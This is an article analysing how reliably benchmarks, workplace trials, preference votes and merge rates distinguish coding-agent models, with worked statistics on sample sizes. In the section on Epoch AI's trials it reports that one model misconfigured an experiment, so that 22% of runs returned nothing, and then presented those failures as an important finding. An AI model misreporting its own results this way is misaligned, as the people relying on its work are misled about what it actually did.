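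OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is consistent with the idea that general and software ability can change separately. Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, although it leads their GDPx benchmark overall. It also gained on Artificial Analysis's general index but not on its coding index. The GDPx software result would be weak evidence alone, because the benchmark has only about 19 tasks per field if they are evenly spread. At a pass rate near 20%, the standard error on 19 tasks is about nine percentage points.

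Google's models are another case where a general score can mislead a software team. In October, Stewart reported that Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 on the general ECI, level with Fable 5.1 and the closest a Gemini model had been to the lead since February. The same month, it scored 26.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, 19 points behind Opus 5.5. Some of that gap could reflect a difference in general ability, since Opus 5.5 was then tied for first on the ECI. But a buyer who read only the ECI would not have expected such a large gap on a test of whether maintainers would merge the code.

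### Equal scores on different tasks

Even within software engineering, models with the same score can succeed on different tasks. Any two of the three models that tied on Senior SWE-Bench disagreed on 28 of the 95 tasks on average. Some of that disagreement is luck, which reruns can measure. Let p_A and p_B be two models' true chances of solving a given task. Then, averaged over the tasks,

disagreement between A and B − disagreement between reruns = average of (p_A − p_B)²

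The right-hand side is the sum g² + ω², where g is the gap between the models' overall pass rates and ω² is how much their difference varies from task to task. Statisticians call ω² a model-by-task interaction, and it is zero if one model is better than the other by the same amount on every task.

Liu and Han's median disagreement rates on the hard tasks make the left-hand side 26% − 13% = 13%, which is an estimate of g² + ω². For two models ten points apart overall, g² is only 1%, which leaves 12% for the interaction. A single score would then describe less than a tenth of the real difference between the models. On a typical task, their chances of success would differ by about 35 points, sometimes in favour of the lower-ranked model.

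Overall ability accounts for much more of the difference when one model is much stronger. Opus 5.5's pass rate on those tasks was about 27 percentage points higher than that of the best of the cheaper models, and a gap of that size makes g² about 7%. These figures are rough because the medians combine many pairs and 45 tasks is a small sample. But they help explain how Ge and colleagues could predict results well with a single ability score for each model. Their data included strong and weak models, whose overall abilities differ a lot, while someone choosing between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models is comparing two with similar overall ability.

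Differences in the models' strengths help a buyer only if they are predictable. If one model reliably does better at database work and another at user interfaces, a team can choose accordingly or use both. But if the differences depend on details nobody can recognise in advance, such as whether a model has seen a similar bug, the team would have to try both models on each task to benefit from them.

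Leaderboards that list scores by category can show patterns that are only chance. Suppose a benchmark has five categories of 20 tasks, and two equally good models disagree on 26% of the tasks. The gap between them in one category has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the largest of the five gaps will typically be around 18 points. Nearly every such comparison would therefore appear to show a speciality.

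Choosing a winner on one half of the tasks and scoring it on the other also guards against luck within a category, because a lead that came only from luck would mostly disappear on the second half. With ten tasks in each half, though, only a very large difference would be detectable. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a ten-point advantage in one category would take about 200 tasks, more than FrontierCode 2.0 has in total.

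## Do the differences show in everyday development work?

At work, developers use coding agents on private code, describe tasks briefly and correct the results as they go. Tests that copy some of these conditions mostly rank the best closed models above open-weight ones, as benchmarks do, but the top closed model varies from test to test.

### Ten tasks from private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) tests agents on production code licensed from companies, so neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. The sources include an events app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that processes bank statements.

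In one task, a company's billing service issues every invoice without tax, and the agent has to add it. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax regardless of the business's setting. The agent also has to keep invoices going out when the tax service rejects an address, and report each settled sale to that service. The request covers all of this in one paragraph, and the agent has to work out where each change belongs.

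Eight agents attempted each of the ten tasks eight times, for 640 attempts in total. The last column converts the published rates into passes:

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Passes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Claude Code | 28.8% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% | 19 |
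| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Kimi Code | 18.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% | 13 |

Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four passes. A single task could account for that lead if Fable 5.1 passed it six times and Astra passed it twice, while the two did equally well on the other nine tasks.

Eight runs per task remove much of the luck in individual attempts, but ten tasks are very few. If models disagree as often here as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the gap between two agents has a standard error of about 12 points. Fable 5.1's five-point lead is less than half a standard error. Even the gap between first and last place, the largest among 28 possible pairs, is 22.5 points, or only about two standard errors. Detecting a true five-point gap would take about 450 tasks with eight runs each, or about 400 tasks with unlimited runs.

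SWE-bench Pro has a larger private set of 276 tasks from 18 startups' codebases, according to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 51.5% (±5.5 points) on it, compared with 61.5% on the public tasks. Morph reports that every model scores lower on the private set and that the models' ranking differs from the one on the public set.

In 2025, Scale Labs tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on public tasks and on private code from startups. The models were almost level on the public tasks, at 23.1% for GPT-5 and 22.7% for Opus 4.1. On the private code, GPT-5 fell to 14.9% and Opus 4.1 to 17.8%. With 276 private tasks, that 2.9-point gap is only about one standard error, so it doesn't establish a difference between the models. Both models' lower scores on private code could reflect contamination of the public tasks, but the startups' code may also be harder to work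 on.

### More tasks and a different leader

Another way to imitate real work is to have engineers write new change requests for existing projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 such requests across 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, about 14 times as many as the average fix in the original SWE-bench. The graders give partial credit but also enforce conditions that a maintainer would require before merging the change.

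Seven models made five attempts at each task in a single harness, which gave each model the tool format its provider uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but the difference was not significant. Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%. Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored between 32% and 34%.

Astra therefore leads Fable 5.1 by 17 points here but trails it by five on Real-SWE. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap here is about four points under the same assumption as before, so chance is very unlikely to explain Astra's lead. The two results may not conflict, because Real-SWE's is so imprecise that Astra could have trailed there through moderately bad luck even if its true lead were 17 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the other two models in both tests, come third and fourth of the four each time.

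The reversal could also come from differences in harness or task selection. On Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, while Pigott ran both in the same harness. Pigott also selected final tasks that were difficult for current frontier models. If that selection relied more on some models' failures than on others', it would have lowered those models' scores.

Specific Labs argues that even well-designed tasks written by experts aren't the ones engineers face in companies. That is a fair point in favour of Real-SWE's tasks, but someone choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 learns more from 100 slightly artificial tasks than from ten authentic ones. For a company that wants to hand over whole jobs, it is more sobering that on 80 of Pigott's tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts.

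### Requests as developers type them

*RealSWE*, which is unrelated to Real-SWE, compares the wording of benchmark tasks with requests that people typed to coding agents. Users stated only the problem, with little or no context, in 88% of the real requests. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks had so little context. Most of the real requests (87%) were casual in tone, while most of the benchmark tasks (94%) were formal.

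The study measured the effect by rewriting SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro tasks in several versions, each with the same bug and fix. Across seven models, realistic requests lowered the pass rate by an average of 6.4 points and sometimes changed the models' ranking. A ranking based on full bug reports may therefore not hold for a developer who types a one-line request.

The tone of a request made little difference. Stating what the program should do and why the user wanted it helped, but most real requests leave this out. Descriptions of the software environment and steps for reproducing the bug used more tokens without a measurable benefit. For many developers, adding a sentence about the desired behaviour may help more than switching between two closely matched models.

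### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

In November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on work that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard for an employee.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they scored each result of an earlier trial, in October, against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks, once each and without human help. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Some of the tasks involved software, such as building interactive data tools, while others were in graphic design or research.

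Closed models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even on these tasks. This matches the benchmark results. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

Astra leads Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general benchmark index but trails it on the software version, as Lee found. The tie in the workplace trial doesn't refute either ranking. If the two models' scores typically differed by 25 points on a task, the gap between their averages over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the trial could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

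One of Astra's mistakes would have been hard to catch with ordinary software tests because it led to a wrong conclusion without stopping the experiment from running. Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean the models saved 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them. They had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An improvement from 50% to 65% may save the user little time, while a smaller improvement that makes the result usable can save them from doing the task at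 all.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including web apps and data analysis but also architecture, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good. The table compares those shares with the developers' own SWE-bench Pro scores from June:

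| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about as much as Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5. On the freelance projects, Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, which was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5.

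The index has 240 projects, so Fable 5 succeeded on 38, Opus 4.8 on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 15. Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it is unlikely to explain the 18-project gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, even if the two succeeded on entirely different projects. The result is evidence that a new generation of models is more useful at work in general. It is weaker evidence that the new generation's lead on a coding benchmark carries over to everyday development, because much of the work in the index isn't programming.

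### What a preference rating means

Other comparisons are based on users' preferences. In a blind vote, a developer enters a request and picks the better of two responses from unnamed models. The website LMArena is known for rankings based on such votes. Improvado, a marketing-software company, reports that Fable 5.1 came first in LMArena's ranking of agents, but with overlapping error bars.

A common way to turn votes into ratings is to give each model a number R and assume that

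probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. With only two models, this reduces to

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

If A wins 550 of 1,000 votes against B, its rating is 35 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 57. Only the gap between ratings is meaningful, because adding 100 to every rating would not change the predictions.

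| Rating gap | Stronger model's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A win rate of 57% doesn't mean that the model completes 57% of tasks, or 14% more than its rival. Suppose developers enter 100 requests. Both models complete 80 of them, and only A completes the other 20, so A's pass rate is 20 points higher. The rating gap depends on how people vote:

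| How people vote | A's wins | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| They notice every failure and otherwise choose at random | 60 | A leads by 70 |
| They notice half of the failures and otherwise choose at random | 55 | A leads by 35 |
| They notice every failure but prefer B on 65% of the other requests | 48 | B leads by 14 |

In the last row, the model that is worse at programming wins because its answers are more pleasant to read. Voters who don't run the code will miss many failures. Voters choose their own requests, and if most of those are easy, the votes depend mainly on presentation. The website also supplies the harness, which may suit one model better than another.

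Kan and colleagues make a similar argument about social media users who criticised GPT-6.2 Astra and praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra came first on their GDPx benchmark, and Neon came sixth with 10.1%, about half of Astra's score. They think users mostly judge how pleasant a model is to work with, because few have problems hard enough to need the best model. They agree that OpenAI's newest models are very unpleasant to work with. But they also call Astra bad at software engineering, so developers' complaints may be right about their own work. Developers who spend all day directing an agent also have good reason to care whether it is pleasant.

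### Merge rates and tests inside products

A company could instead count how many of each agent's pull requests its engineers merge. This measures decisions that people make in their normal work, but engineers also decide which model gets which job. In this invented example, they give the harder jobs to model A because they trust it more:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy jobs merged | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
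| Hard jobs merged | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All jobs merged | 67% | 82% |

Model A is better at both easy and hard jobs, but its overall merge rate is 15 points lower because a larger share of its jobs are hard. Comparing the models separately on easy and hard jobs solves this problem only if the records show how hard each job was. METR's merge study avoided the problem by having maintainers review patches for a fixed set of tasks without knowing which model wrote them.

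Merge rates can mislead in other ways. A developer may throw away three bad attempts and open a pull request for the fourth, and the records would show one success out of one. Someone may rewrite half of the agent's code before merging it. Projects also differ in how strict they are, so a model popular with hobbyists, who often approve their own changes, could have a higher merge rate than one popular with companies that have formal reviews.

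The maker of a coding product can keep users' choice of model from skewing the comparison by assigning models at random. The company gives half of its users model A and half model B, in the same harness, and compares how often they keep the code. Large differences in skill or type of work should then average out between the groups. If users keep about 60% of the changes, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes roughly 9,400 independent changes per model. A popular product could collect that many quickly, although several changes from one user provide less information than the same number from different users.

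Random assignment doesn't stop the harness from favoring one model. A company that has spent a year adjusting its prompts to one model will probably get worse results from a new one at first. Developers may also keep code that later turns out to be wrong. Once they notice that their model is good, they may give it harder jobs, so the share of code they keep could stay the same while they get more done.

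### From a benchmark gap to a developer's output

Real-SWE, Epoch AI's trials and the Remote Labor Index all test agents working alone, so they can't show whether developers produce more with a higher-scoring model. Trials that compare developers with and without AI do measure output, but if developers finish 20% more work with one model, we still don't know how much they would finish with another. Comparing two such trials doesn't help much, because the developers, jobs and harnesses will usually differ too.

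A simple calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose a job takes a developer 120 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 30 minutes writing the request and checking the result, and does the job by hand if the agent fails. At a pass rate p, the average time in minutes is

30 + (1 − p) × 120

The table treats the FrontierCode 2.0 scores as pass rates:

| Agent | Pass rate | Average time per job |
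|---|---|---|
| None | – | 120 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 95 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 99 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 129 minutes |

Either of the top two models saves the developer more than 20 minutes per job, and choosing the better one saves about three more. Using Kimi K3 would take the developer longer than working without an agent. In practice the differences would be smaller, because FrontierCode's tasks are unusually hard, developers can often repair a faulty patch instead of starting again, and they learn which jobs not to delegate. If the jobs given to an agent fill only a third of the working week, the effect on total output is smaller still.

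Judging by the same figures, a trial would need about 5,300 jobs with each model to detect the difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, even if jobs differed only in whether the agent succeeded. About 40 jobs with each would be enough to detect the difference between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.
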